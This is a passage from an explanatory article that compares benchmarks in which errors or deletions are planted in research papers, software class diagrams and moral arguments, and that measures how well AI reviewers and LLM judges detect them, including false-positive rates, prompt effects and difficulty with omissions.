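In astrophysics the rise is statistically significant only for citations. In machine learning it is significant for everything except general issues, where the rate falls sharply at the middle level before rising again.

The subtle general issues are typos, broken references and small slips in notation, which a reader can spot within a single sentence. The middle level includes evidence that the paper never presents and descriptions that conflict with its methods or results, so a reviewer has to compare distant passages to catch them. On average, the systems caught 71% of the subtle issues in the machine-learning papers but only 45% of the middle-level ones. Severity labels reflect how much damage an error does, not how easily a reader can find it.

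Some of the subtle errors may do no damage. One of the citation errors removes "Schechter-like" from a description of another paper's mathematical model. The shorter description is less informative but still true, so a reviewer who passes over it has hardly made a mistake. The screening software checked that the text had changed and that the file still compiled, but not whether the paper had become worse. A few edits like this one could explain part of the low detection rate for subtle citation errors.

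### What a detailed prompt changes

The detailed prompt helped the weaker models most. It raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's total from 11.9% to 37.3% in astrophysics and from 11.1% to 51.1% in machine learning. Claude Opus 4.7 also improved in both fields. GPT-5.5, which already did well when asked for an ordinary report, gained less than one point in astrophysics but 17 in machine learning.

With the one-sentence request, Claude Code read the astrophysics papers and wrote its reports without running any code. With the detailed instructions, it wrote and ran 21 Python programs to check figures and equations, and caught 91% of the numerical errors instead of 42%. The model and the available tools were the same in both cases, so a low detection rate under a vague prompt is poor evidence that a model cannot find an error.

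Zubeldia and colleagues also tried a 471-word prompt that mostly just named the four types of error and gave brief examples. In astrophysics, it raised Claude Opus 4.7 to 52.5%, slightly below its result with the detailed prompt, and GPT-5.5 to 68.9%, above its result with the detailed prompt. With the short prompt, Skepthical's advantage over GPT-5.5 shrank to less than two points in both fields, well within the margin of error. Much of the improvement seems to come from telling the model what to look for. That help makes the test easier than real reviewing, because an editor doesn't know in advance what kinds of error a manuscript contains.

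### False alarms on clean papers

The false-positive rate here is the share of a reviewer's objections to the clean copies that were clearly wrong. Excluding the two small fine-tuned reviewers, all nine systems in the main comparison had rates below 9% in astrophysics. In machine learning, six of the nine were below 10%, but the three general models with the detailed prompt ranged from 11.5% to 22.7%. Skepthical's rates were among the lowest, at 2.8% in astrophysics (about three of the 106 objections it raised to 15 papers) and 4.0% in machine learning.

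The short prompt led to a higher share of false objections. In astrophysics, 17% to 27% of the three general models' objections were false, compared with 3% to 6% under the detailed prompt. GPT-5.5 therefore detected more errors with the short prompt, but a larger share of its objections were false. Objections to mathematics were the least reliable. Among those raised by the stronger systems, 30% were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

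These rates are less certain than the detection rates because deciding whether an objection to an unaltered paper is justified takes an opinion about the paper, while checking whether a review mentions a known error is fairly easy. The three models on the panel agreed only moderately on general issues. Ambiguous objections did not count as false, which keeps the rates down, and no person checked this part of the scoring.

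### Errors in eight fields

In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) covered a wider range of subjects, including econometrics, genomics, particle physics and pure mathematics. They planted 3,365 errors in 74 papers from eight fields, but ran the strongest models on only 24 papers. A comment counted as a catch only if it quoted the altered passage and an LLM judge decided that it explained the same error. This is stricter than the test in FLAWS, where identifying the right passage was enough.

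The best combination was GPT-5.5 running inside OpenAIReview, an open-source system from a Chicago laboratory. The system goes through a paper one passage at a time and keeps a running summary of definitions and claims, similar to ProReviewer's log. It caught 71.6% of the errors, compared with 59.8% for GPT-5.5 reviewing the whole paper at once on its own.

| Type of error | Example | GPT-5.5 alone | GPT-5.5 in OpenAIReview |
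|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental | treating a p-value of 0.20 as strong evidence of an effect | 67.0% | 85.2% |
| False claim | saying that a higher prediction error means better predictions | 67.0% | 83.3% |
| Reasoning in proofs | proving a result for positive numbers and asserting it for all numbers | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| Symbols and numbers in equations | replacing a plus sign with a minus sign | 45.8% | 47.3% |

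The running summary helped most with experimental errors and false claims, and hardly at all with altered equations, where the evidence is often nearby. The system caught 91.8% of the errors in econometrics but only 45.7% in computational complexity, a branch of theoretical computer science. In mathematics, GPT-5.5 alone caught 79.3%, compared with 62.1% for the system.

The figure for reasoning errors is the least certain. It appears to be based on only about 20 errors in two papers, judging by the published percentages and their margins of error. If 14 of 20 errors were caught, the true rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. On the full set of papers, four cheaper models, each run separately in OpenAIReview, caught an average of 54% of the reasoning errors.

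Some of the planted errors may not be errors. One of the researchers examined 40 and judged 33 valid, 2 harmless and 5 ambiguous. Nguyen and colleagues did not measure false positives on these papers, and *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* has no figure for them either. User votes on the public version of OpenAIReview, which ran on a Claude model, are a partial substitute. Users voted on 690 of its comments and disliked 283. An LLM judge classed 109 of the disliked comments as false positives and another 49 as trivial. But users voted on only 2.5% of the comments they saw, so these counts are weak evidence about the rest.

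### Which errors test reasoning

A total such as 70.6% or 71.6% combines very different tasks. In Zubeldia and colleagues' benchmark, half of the errors are in numbers or citations and another quarter are in mathematics. Only the clear and blatant general issues, about 60 of the 357 errors, resemble a conclusion that goes beyond its evidence, and some of those are references to the wrong figure. Checking whether 13 hours divided by 200 is about 4 minutes takes simple arithmetic, so the main difficulty is thinking to check it.

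In Nguyen and colleagues' benchmark, 221 of the 3,365 errors are faults in proofs. The 979 experimental errors, which include reversed causes and misread results, also concern reasoning in a broad sense, but a reader can spot many of them without knowing the paper's argument. For example, anyone trained in statistics can reject the sentence about a p-value of 0.20 without reading the rest of the paper. That may be why the best system detected 85% of such errors, while ProReviewer identified only 27% of Dycke and Gurevych's broken links.

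FLAWS is closer to a test of reasoning, since each of its errors undermines a claim that the paper depends on. But its filter makes its rates hard to compare with the others'. The errors in the *BMJ* papers were mostly faults of study design. Biased randomization, for example, undermines a trial's conclusion, but a reviewer can recognize it from a checklist of common faults.

### Comparing people with models

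The *BMJ* reviewers' 30% can't be compared directly with the 70% or 80% of the best AI systems, because none of the experiments gave the same damaged papers to people and to models. The errors and the instructions also differed. The *BMJ* reviewers wrote an ordinary report for an editor, while the highest-scoring models were told to search for particular kinds of error. The closest equivalent to the human task was a one-sentence request for a referee report, and with that prompt the three general models caught between 11% and 64% of the errors.

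The human figures are also averages over hundreds of volunteers, while the headline AI figures are for the best of many systems. Individual reviewers varied widely, and *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of academic publishing, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 errors for the first *BMJ* paper. A reviewer one standard deviation above the average would have found about 4.5 of the nine major errors. Pooling raises the AI figures too. Nguyen and colleagues' six models together caught 83.3% of the errors, nearly 12 percentage points more than the best model alone.

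Models are much faster than human reviewers. According to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, the *BMJ* reviewers spent just under two hours on each manuscript. The general models in Zubeldia and colleagues' test took a minute or two, and Skepthical took about 24 minutes and cost $2.41. A journal could run several AI reviewers on every submission and ask a person to check their objections, as long as checking false alarms did not use up the time saved.

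Human and AI reviewers also comment on different things. Nguyen and colleagues compared the official human reviews of 70 conference papers with comments from three AI systems. People wrote 39% of all comments but 80% of those about novelty and other matters that concern the whole paper. The AI systems wrote most of the comments on particular claims, experiments and equations. Planted errors are nearly always in particular passages, so these tests favor the kind of reviewing that AI systems already do most.

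## Deleted information in research papers

Reviewers could find most of the errors described so far by checking what the paper stated, but a deletion can leave every remaining sentence true and consistent. To notice the deletion, a reviewer has to know what a complete paper of that kind would contain.

In an invented example, a paper reports that a training course raised participants' "resilience score" from 3.1 to 3.5. Changing 3.5 to 5.3 would make the figure conflict with the paper's table. Deleting the sentence explaining that the score is the average of twelve questionnaire answers would create no conflict, so the reader would have to think to ask how the score was calculated.

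In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this difference on a simpler task by asking models to review answer keys meant to list every acceptable answer to a question. The models detected wrongly added answers six to seven times as often as missing ones. Subtracting false alarms on correct keys reduces the ratio to about three to one. An added answer is already in the key for the reviewer to check, but to notice a missing one, the reviewer has to think of an answer that the key's author did not.

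### One hundred errors in psychology papers

Deletions made the benchmark in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* difficult. Paul Litvak built it from ten open-access psychology papers with help from Anthropic's Claude. They created a taxonomy of 62 kinds of error, covering statistics, causal claims, generalizability and whether a measure captures what it is supposed to. They then used it to create 100 errors, ten per paper.

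The errors in the first version were so basic that the models solved it immediately. Litvak found that making good errors required deleting some key passages as well as altering text. One deletion removed a statistical transformation required for a meta-analysis, which combines the results of several studies. Another removed the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated a study's main measure, so readers could no longer tell whether that measure supported the paper's claims.

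Two disclosures were deleted from a third paper. One concerned *pre-registration*, which means publishing a study's plan before collecting the data. The other stated that the researchers had reported all their measures, experimental manipulations and data exclusions. Without these statements, readers have less protection against *p-hacking*, which means trying many analyses and reporting the ones that give a significant result.

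The systems saw only the damaged papers. An LLM judge then checked whether any of their comments matched a planted error.

| System | Errors caught | Comments on the ten papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 60 | 421 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59 | 310 |
| Refine.ink (commercial reviewer) | 57 | 305 |
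| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 56 | 278 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking | 52 | 227 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36 | 200 |
| Reviewer3 (commercial reviewer) | 30 | 125 |

Every system missed the same seven errors, and all seven were deletions, including the missing disclosures. This suggests that deletions are harder to catch, but how strongly depends on how many of the 100 errors were deletions, which Litvak does not report. If all the errors were equally hard to catch, the chance that all seven missed errors would be deletions is below 1% if 50 of the 100 were deletions, and about 20% if 80 were.

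The systems that caught more errors also tended to write more comments. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning wrote about 51 comments per paper, of which about seven matched a planted error. Nobody knows how many of the other comments were correct, because the original papers had faults of their own and Litvak did not measure false positives. Ten planted errors is also a lot for one paper. Zubeldia and colleagues planted only four in each copy to keep it closer to a typical paper.

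Litvak acknowledges the other weaknesses. This was largely one person's project, and Litvak only spot-checked the errors and the judge's matches, so some of the planted errors may not be errors. With only 100 errors, a difference of a few catches between two systems means little. All ten papers report empirical psychology, which has its own conventions about disclosure, so the results may not carry over to other fields.

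### Pooling the reviewers

Together, the general models caught 91 of the errors, 20 more than the best of them alone. Adding the two commercial reviewers raised the total to 93. Nguyen and colleagues gained less from pooling six models, about 12 percentage points. Pooling helps because different models miss different errors. Running the same model on the papers three times found no additional errors, although Litvak did not try settings that would make the model's output more varied.

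The earlier calculation for three independent human reviewers can also show how much the misses of the eleven systems in the table overlap. If the systems' misses were independent, the pool would have missed about 0.015 errors on average, so it should have caught everything. If their misses overlapped as much as possible, the pool would have missed 29, the same number as the best system. The pool actually missed seven, which is between these extremes.

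Several rows of the table show the same model with different settings, so their misses were likely to overlap. But even one system from each company (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Refine.ink and Reviewer3) would together miss only about two errors if their misses were independent. So the seven deletions probably share something that makes them hard for all current systems, and adding more reviewers of the same kind may not help.

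Refine.ink found the most errors that the best model had missed. It was strong on study design, statistics and internal consistency, but among the weakest on completeness of reporting, the category that would cover many deletions. It cost about $50 per paper, compared with $0.30 for GPT-5.5.

The larger drawback of pooling is that an editor would have to sort through all the comments. The eleven systems wrote 3,641 comments on ten papers, and many are presumably duplicates. Pooling also accumulates scoring mistakes, because an error counts as caught if the judge wrongly accepts a match from any one system.

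### Finding missing lines with the original in view

Litvak relates the missed deletions to an earlier finding that models struggle to spot missing text even when they can see the original. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, then asked them to list the missing lines. The 4,302 documents were poems, sequences of numbers, and pull requests (proposed changes to a program) from the code-sharing site GitHub. The task requires no expertise, and a simple program that compares the two versions would get every answer right.

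The score, called F1, penalizes both missed lines and false alarms:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{missing lines correctly listed}}{\text{lines listed}+\text{lines actually missing}}$$

If ten lines are missing and a model lists twelve, eight of them correctly, its F1 is 16/22, or 73%. Simply copying out the whole poem would list every missing line but earn a low score. These are the results for five of the 14 models:

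| Model | Poems | Numbers | Pull requests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 | 42.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 | 14.7 |

Fu and colleagues then tested three models by inserting lines about Harry Potter instead of deleting lines. The models scored about 99% on poems and at least 86% on pull requests. With deletions, the same models scored 30% to 74% on poems and 29% to 36% on pull requests. The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because a line about Harry Potter stands out in an old poem even without the original, while noticing a missing line may require comparing the two versions.

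The proposed explanation is that an LLM's *attention* mechanism has nothing to select where a line has been deleted. Attention determines which parts of the input the model draws on by scoring the relevance of a "key" attached to each piece of text, and a deleted line has no key in the edited copy. To test this, Fu and colleagues put the words "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score with thinking turned off rose from 66.9 to 83.3, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2 to 62.1.

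These gains fit the explanation but do not establish it, because the marker also shows where each gap is, which would help a human reader just as much. The deleted line also still has a key in the original document, so a model could in principle attend to it there and look for its match in the copy.

Newer results suggest that the problem is less fundamental than it seemed. *Croissant Tasks* (2026), which proposes a standard format for describing AI evaluations, includes a rerun of the test with Claude 4 Sonnet. The model scored 98.6 on poems and 100 on numbers, after the researchers split the work into smaller batches to stop it from losing track of its instructions. On pull requests it scored only 23 or 45, depending on the prompt. But it found 93% to nearly 100% of the missing lines, and lost most of its marks for also listing lines that were still present.

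A perfect score on *AbsenceBench* would not show that a model can notice a gap in a research paper. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only the deletion of exact text, not missing evidence or reasoning steps. A reviewer also has no original to compare the paper with, and usually has only one or two gaps to find, while the benchmark deleted a tenth of the lines. Models tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing.

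### Turning a gap into a list of questions

Medical notes are an intermediate case because the judge can check the note against a source but does not see the complete version of the note. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave judges the transcript of a medical consultation and a note summarizing it. Some notes lacked a fact from the transcript, such as an allergy, and others contained an added or altered fact. They measured how often a judge scored the flawed note below the complete version, where guessing would give 0.5. Eight versions of the judge reached 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on missing ones.

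Telling the judge to look for omissions, or asking it eight times, did little to help it tell complete notes from incomplete ones. It worked better to have a model list the facts in the transcript, then check whether each one appeared in the note. This replaces the open question "Is anything missing?" with specific ones, such as "Does the note mention the allergy?" One version of the method flagged 37% of the notes with an omission and 6% of the complete ones. The best of the original eight scoring judges flagged 8% and 7% at its usual threshold. The method still missed most omissions, but it clearly improved on the judges' near-random performance.

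A research paper has no transcript to check it against, so a judge has to know the field to tell what the paper should contain. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Critical Limitations within Scientific Research?*, tested whether related papers could supply that knowledge. They planted weaknesses in language-processing papers, in some cases by removing a comparison with an established method or an experiment that isolates one component's effect, and told the models which aspect of the paper to examine. GPT-4o identified 46% of the weaknesses unaided and 62% after reading extracts from related papers, while human reviewers identified 82%. Related papers show what researchers in the field normally report, which may be what GPT-4o lacked. Weaker models gained only four to six percentage points. All of these figures include planted weaknesses that were not deletions.

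People may not share the models' particular difficulty with omissions. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught a quarter to a third of the omissions and a similar share of the factual errors. The doctors' task was different from the models', so the comparison is only indirect.

Deleting a fact completely is also difficult. In the medical notes, about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place, and 44% of attempts to remove every trace of a fact failed a check by other models, mostly because the fact remained elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. Research papers also repeat information in abstracts, tables and captions. Unless Litvak's papers were fully checked, some of the "missing" information may still be there.

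### When a missing disclosure is an error

Litvak argues that a careful reviewer of the paper without disclosures would ask whether the researchers had left out any measures. The researchers can answer this question in a sentence, and it is important because readers have no other easy way to learn about measures that the paper never mentions.

But the deletion changed only the report of the study. Sound research can lack a pre-registered plan, especially if it is exploratory. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026) argues that pre-registration is a useful habit but a poor universal requirement, because requiring it leads authors to neglect work that earns no credit, such as better theory. A reviewer who asks every author about pre-registration would also catch this deletion without noticing anything specific to this paper.

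Researchers who pre-registered a study usually mention it, so when a paper doesn't, a reader can reasonably assume they didn't pre-register and trust the results a little less without writing a comment. A reviewer has more reason to ask about unreported measures, because it is harder to tell what their absence from the paper means. If the deleted sentence explained the main measure and readers can no longer tell how the researchers calculated it, they can't judge the results, and a reviewer who doesn't ask has made a mistake by almost any standard.

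Whether a reviewer should catch a missing disclosure depends largely on the instructions. If a journal requires a statement that the authors have reported all measures, a reviewer who overlooks its absence has failed at the job. The journal can also add the requirement to a checklist, which gives the reviewer a specific question to answer, and questions of this kind helped with medical notes. If the journal simply asks for a review, a reviewer who can raise only a few points may reasonably leave out the question of whether all measures were reported. That hardly excuses GPT-5.5, which made about 51 comments per paper without including that question.

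## Defects planted in software designs

A software design is easier to check for gaps than a research paper because it often comes with a written description of what the system must handle. Delcourt and colleagues planted defects in such designs and had LLM judges compare each damaged design with its description.

### One description, several good diagrams

A *domain class diagram* shows the kinds of things a system deals with. Each kind is a box, called a class, that lists its properties, called attributes. Lines between the boxes show how the classes are related. A diagram for a library might have a Book class with a title, a Member class with a name, and a line showing that members borrow books.

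Designers can draw different but equally good diagrams from the same description. If library members borrow books for three weeks, one designer might attach the due date to the line between Member and Book, while another adds a class called Loan. A third might separate Book from Copy because the library owns several copies of some titles. In an example from Delcourt and colleagues, patients book appointments with doctors. One diagram might include a receptionist, and another might cover the same work with a general class for bookings.

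Most of the base diagrams came from a public collection that Verbruggen, Netz and colleagues assembled from university exercises and a textbook (*Toward a Community-Curated Golden Dataset of UML Models*). Teachers had used the 45 exercises in courses and improved them after student feedback. Delcourt and colleagues added five simpler diagrams of their own, with about 24 elements each, compared with 54 per diagram in the collection.

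They then applied 11 mutation operators to each of the 50 diagrams and left the descriptions unchanged. Five operators are simple programs that remove, add or reverse an element chosen at random. The other six use an LLM to invent an element that does not belong. In three cases the diagram had nothing suitable to change, which left 547 mutants.

Pairing each of three models with each of two prompts, one more detailed than the other, gave six judges. The models were the open model gemma4:e4b and OpenAI's gpt-5-mini and gpt-5.3-codex. Each judge read each mutant once and listed the design issues it found, which produced 3,282 lists.

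### Matching complaints to defects

Nobody could read all those lists, so a program decided whether each one named the planted defect. Every operator produces a short description of the damage, such as "the class Library is missing". An *embedding model* turns this description, and each issue on the judge's list, into a long series of numbers called a vector. Sentences with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions. The program measures this with the cosine of the angle between two vectors $a$ and $b$:

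$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a_1b_1+a_2b_2+\dots+a_nb_n}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

where $\lVert a\rVert$ is the length of $a$. Two vectors that point the same way have a cosine of 1, and two at right angles have a cosine of 0. The judge catches the defect if at least one issue on its list reaches 0.55.

Suppose the defect description is "the class Library is missing", and a judge writes, "There is no Library class, although the description mentions several branches." The program should count a match because the complaint is the same, even though the wording differs. But the program might also count a match if the judge writes, "The class Library is unnecessary", which makes the opposite complaint in nearly the same words as the defect description.

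Other embedding models do make this kind of mistake. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026), one model gave a similarity of 0.96 to an instruction to withhold a study drug from patients with chest tightness and an instruction to administer it to them. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation. One model gave the paraphrase a similarity of 0.82 and the negation 0.94. That example is worse than average, however. For the sentence pairs that people had rated most alike, the models on average placed the paraphrase closer to the original than the negation 77% of the time.

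A judge is more likely to wrongly match two different complaints about the same part of the diagram than to call an absent class unnecessary, which it will seldom do. For example, if the planted defect is that Book has lost its title, a judge might match it to a complaint that Book has no publication date, because both report a missing attribute in the same class.

To choose the threshold, Delcourt and colleagues labeled 209 of gpt-5-mini's lists by hand. At 0.55, 86% of the matches the program reported were real (its precision), and it found 95% of the real matches (its recall). The program therefore credits judges with more catches than they made. The overall detection rate was 82.4%, and if the same precision and recall hold for all the lists, the true rate is

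$$\frac{0.824\times0.86}{0.95}\approx 0.75$$

Even this figure may be too high, because Delcourt and colleagues picked the threshold that worked best on those 209 lists and then measured its accuracy on the same lists. They also acknowledge that other models' complaints may be worded differently from gpt-5-mini's.

### How easy defects raise the average

The table gives the detection rate for each operator, pooled over the six judges. The library examples are invented.

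| What the operator does | Example | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Removes a class | Member disappears | 72.6% |
| Removes an attribute | Book loses its title | 62.3% |
| Removes a relationship | no line joins Member and Book | 72.8% |
| Adds an irrelevant relationship | a line joins Member and Publisher | 77.5% |
| Reverses a relationship | books borrow members | 76.3% |
| Adds a technical class | DatabaseConnection | 86.6% |
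| Adds a technical attribute | Member gains a cache key | 92.6% |
| Adds a plausible class that the description does not justify | Librarian | 76.5% |
| Adds a plausible attribute that the description does not justify | Book gains a page count | 77.2% |
| Adds a class from another domain | Aircraft | 95.8% |
| Adds an attribute from another domain | Book gains a blood type | 97.8% |

The judges caught almost every element from an unrelated domain, such as an aircraft in a library system, which is easy to spot without reading the description closely. Removed elements were the hardest to catch, as omissions were in research papers, even though here the judge could check the description to see what was missing. The matching program may account for some of the difference, because a judge that flags an added class will probably repeat its name, while one that notices a missing class has to come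 up with a name, which is harder to match.

The average depends heavily on the mix of operators. The 11 rates have a mean of 80.7%, slightly below the published total of 82.4%. Every operator made nearly the same number of mutants, so the two figures should nearly match, and one of the published figures may be a little off. The mean is 97% for the two operators that borrow from another domain, 77.2% for the other nine, and 69% for the three removal operators alone. The judges are the same throughout, so a single overall rate is hard to interpret without the list of operators. Delcourt and colleagues suggest reporting the easiest operators separately, as a check of basic ability, or leaving them out of repeated tests to save money.

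Some of the harder operators may not create defects. The one that adds a plausible class could add a receptionist to the appointment system, a choice that Delcourt and colleagues describe as legitimate. They still count such additions as defects under the study's modeling rules, which favor diagrams that stick closely to the description. A judge that follows a looser convention would accept the receptionist and lose a point for it. This may partly explain why the judges caught only about 77% of the plausible additions.

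A judge can also miss a defect because it cannot understand the file. Delcourt and colleagues avoided most of this problem by using PlantUML, a notation that describes diagrams in plain text. Designs in industry are often harder to read. Fukuda, Nakagawa and colleagues (2025) report in *Development of Automated Software Design Document Review Methods Using Large Language Models* that Japanese companies write more than half of their design documents in Excel, often with complicated tables. When the researchers exported such a table in a simple text format, the model often could not understand it well enough to review it. Converting the tables to a format that distinguishes headings from values considerably improved the detection of defects.

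### Judges that complain too much

A high detection rate is only useful if most of the judge's other complaints are valid. To measure whether they are, Delcourt and colleagues ran the six judges on ten undamaged diagrams, the five simple ones and five from the collection. The judges reported 428 issues. Two annotators labeled each issue, and a fifth person settled disagreements and uncertain cases. *Precision* here is the share of a judge's reported issues that were valid.

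| Judges | Planted defects detected | Precision on undamaged diagrams |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.3-codex | 87.1% | 63.7% |
| gpt-5-mini | 86.6% | 35.5% |
| gemma4:e4b | 73.4% | 31.6% |
| More detailed prompt | 87.0% | 48.6% |
| Less detailed prompt | 77.7% | 26.9% |

gpt-5-mini's detection rate is almost as high as the best model's, but its precision is close to the worst. A designer who used it would have to discard nearly two bad complaints for every good one, whereas gpt-5.3-codex made more good complaints than bad ones. A developer who looked only at detection rates would see no reason to pay for the better model.

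A judge that writes long lists will make some of its catches by luck. The judges reported about three issues per simple diagram and eleven per diagram from the collection. If each unfounded complaint had a 5% chance of matching a planted defect by accident, a figure chosen only for illustration, three such complaints would produce at least one match 14% of the time (1 − 0.95³), and eleven would do so 43% of the time. But luck is unlikely to explain most of the catches, because the judges did better on the simple diagrams, where their lists were shorter.

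The researchers could measure how often matches occur by chance by comparing each defect description with the judge's complaints about the undamaged diagram. If "the title of Book is missing" matches a complaint about a diagram in which Book still has its title, the match is accidental. Subtracting the rate of such matches would serve the same purpose as subtracting reactions to neutral edits. Delcourt and colleagues do not report this comparison.

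At least one AI judge rejected correct and incorrect code almost equally often. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) asked eight models whether pieces of code were correct, and checked their answers against software tests. The smallest model, DeepSeek Coder 1.3B, rejected 21% of the Java functions that failed their tests and 18% of those that passed.

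A judge that reports one obvious fault and stops has perfect precision, however many faults it misses. Precision also depends on how many faults there are to find. In a faultless diagram every complaint is wrong, so even an excellent judge would score zero. The diagrams in this study were evidently not faultless, because the published percentages imply that annotators upheld between 135 and 210 of the 428 complaints, though many of these were probably different judges reporting the same fault. Either these well-used teaching examples still contain real mistakes, or the annotators upheld criticisms of choices that a teacher would defend. The annotators agreed only weakly with one another, so the second explanation is hard to dismiss.

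The more detailed prompt improved both measures, so a judge does not always have to give up precision to detect more.

### What six judges can show

Delcourt and colleagues compared the six judges' rankings by detection rate and by precision to see whether planted defects could replace some of the expensive manual checking. The correlation between the two measures was 0.624, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. The same judge scored higher on both measures in 11 of the 15 possible pairs.

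They describe the correlation as moderate to strong, but six data points can't establish that. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.38 to 0.95, so the data are compatible with anything from a modest negative relationship to an almost perfect positive one. The agreement on 11 of 15 pairs is also weak evidence, because two unrelated rankings would agree on at least 11 pairs about 14% of the time. Both calculations understate the uncertainty, because they assume the six judges are independent when there are only three models, each used twice.

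A larger sample would not remove the other difficulty. The two measures are meant to differ, since detection falls when a judge misses defects and precision falls when it invents them. In both the planted-defect test and the manual check, gpt-5.3-codex was the best model and the more detailed prompt was better, which helps someone choosing between those options. But a developer who relied on planted defects alone would not have learned how much worse gpt-5-mini was. Delcourt and colleagues therefore recommend the method for early comparisons and for finding particular weaknesses, with people still needed to assess false complaints.

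### Checking one requirement at a time

*MCeT* (Ahmed, Song and colleagues, 2025) reused pairs of diagrams and descriptions in which other researchers had altered only the descriptions. Delcourt and colleagues name it as the closest earlier work but mistakenly credit it with introducing flaws into such pairs by hand.

That material came from Ferrari, Abualhaija and Arora (2024), in *Model Generation from Requirements with LLMs*. They took 28 sets of written requirements from industrial projects and made altered versions, some with realistic revisions and others with ambiguities, contradictions or gaps. GPT-3.5 then drew a *sequence diagram* for each version, showing the order in which the parts of the system exchange messages. Two of the researchers scored the diagrams and recorded their faults. These faults were GPT-3.5's own mistakes, some of them caused by the flaws added to the requirements.

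Ahmed and colleagues used 76 of these diagrams to test ways of finding faults, mainly with the small model GPT-4o-mini. The simplest was to give the model the whole diagram and all the requirements at once. Their tool, MCeT, adds two narrower checks, a second that compares each message in the diagram with the requirements and a third that looks for each requirement in the diagram. It then discards any complaint from the first two checks that conflicts with a requirement the third found to be satisfied. The people's notes contained about 135 faults.

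| Check | Human-reported faults found | Precision | Issues per diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole diagram at once | 34.1% | 58% | 1.8 |
| One message at a time | 31.9% | 50% | 6.6 |
| One requirement at a time | 59.3% | 86% | 11.6 |
| All three | 68.1% | 72% | 20.1 |
| All three, conflicts discarded | 65.2% | 81% | 15.2 |

Most of the improvement comes from checking the requirements one by one, which produced a list of complaints that was both longer and more accurate. A long list is therefore not in itself a sign of a bad judge. Checking the messages one by one did much worse, partly because a message that is missing from the diagram is never checked. The last step removed 211 false complaints but also 158 true ones, which shows the trade-off between detection and precision. Ahmed and colleagues suggest keeping all the complaints for safety-critical systems, where a missed fault has serious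 consequences, and discarding the conflicts in exploratory projects.

The share of faults found is somewhat uncertain because the human notes could be vague. In one, the person wrote only that not all the structural elements were included, so an issue about a single missing element could count as a match. Two of the tool's developers decided what counted as a match, after reaching good agreement on a first batch.

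The notes were also far from complete, since MCeT reported 391 valid issues that the people had not written down. The 65.2% therefore covers only the recorded faults. Planted defects avoid this problem, but a list of operators cannot guarantee that they resemble mistakes a model would really make, like those in Ferrari's diagrams.

Newer models may need less help. In a sample of eight diagrams with 14 recorded faults, DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, found 7 when it checked each whole diagram at once, while GPT-4o-mini found 3. DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning showed that it went through the requirements one at a time without being told to. With MCeT's extra checks and the final filter, each model found 10.

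## Flaws in moral and philosophical arguments

Unlike a software design, a moral argument has no specification to check it against, and careful readers may reject its conclusion. An AI judge's low score may therefore reflect a flaw in the argument or disagreement with its conclusion. Planted flaws can still test a judge if people can tell that an argument has become worse without deciding whether its conclusion is true.

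Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) defend a similar assumption in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. One of their examples is utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that does the most good overall. Although philosophers have not settled whether utilitarianism is correct, an objection about infinite amounts of good is clearly irrelevant if the defender has limited the view to finite cases.

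### Damaging Singer's famine argument

Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) is one of the best-known essays in modern ethics, and philosophers still dispute its conclusion. In paraphrase, the core of the argument is:

1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. If people can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, they ought to do so.
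3. By giving to famine relief, people in rich countries can prevent such suffering and death without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance.
4. Therefore, people in rich countries ought to give to famine relief.

Six small changes give quite different results:

| Change | Does the conclusion still follow? | Is the argument worse? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete premise 1 | yes, once the reader supplies the premise | hardly |
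| Delete premise 2 | no | yes |
| Change "ought" to "may" in premise 2 | no | yes |
| Change "ought" to "may" in the conclusion | yes | less interesting, but just as sound |
| Add "Every gift to famine relief saves a life" | yes | less accurate, but the support is the same |
| Reverse the conclusion | no | yes |

Almost everyone accepts premise 1, so a judge that ignores its deletion has made no mistake. Premise 2 is the controversial one, because it requires people to keep giving until the next gift would mean sacrificing something comparably important. Without it, the text goes from what people can do to what they must do without stating the principle readers are supposed to accept. In the full essay, however, Singer supports the principle with the example of a child drowning in a shallow pond, whom a passer-by should rescue even if it means getting their clothes muddy. If the mutant keeps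 that example, readers can infer much of the missing premise from it.

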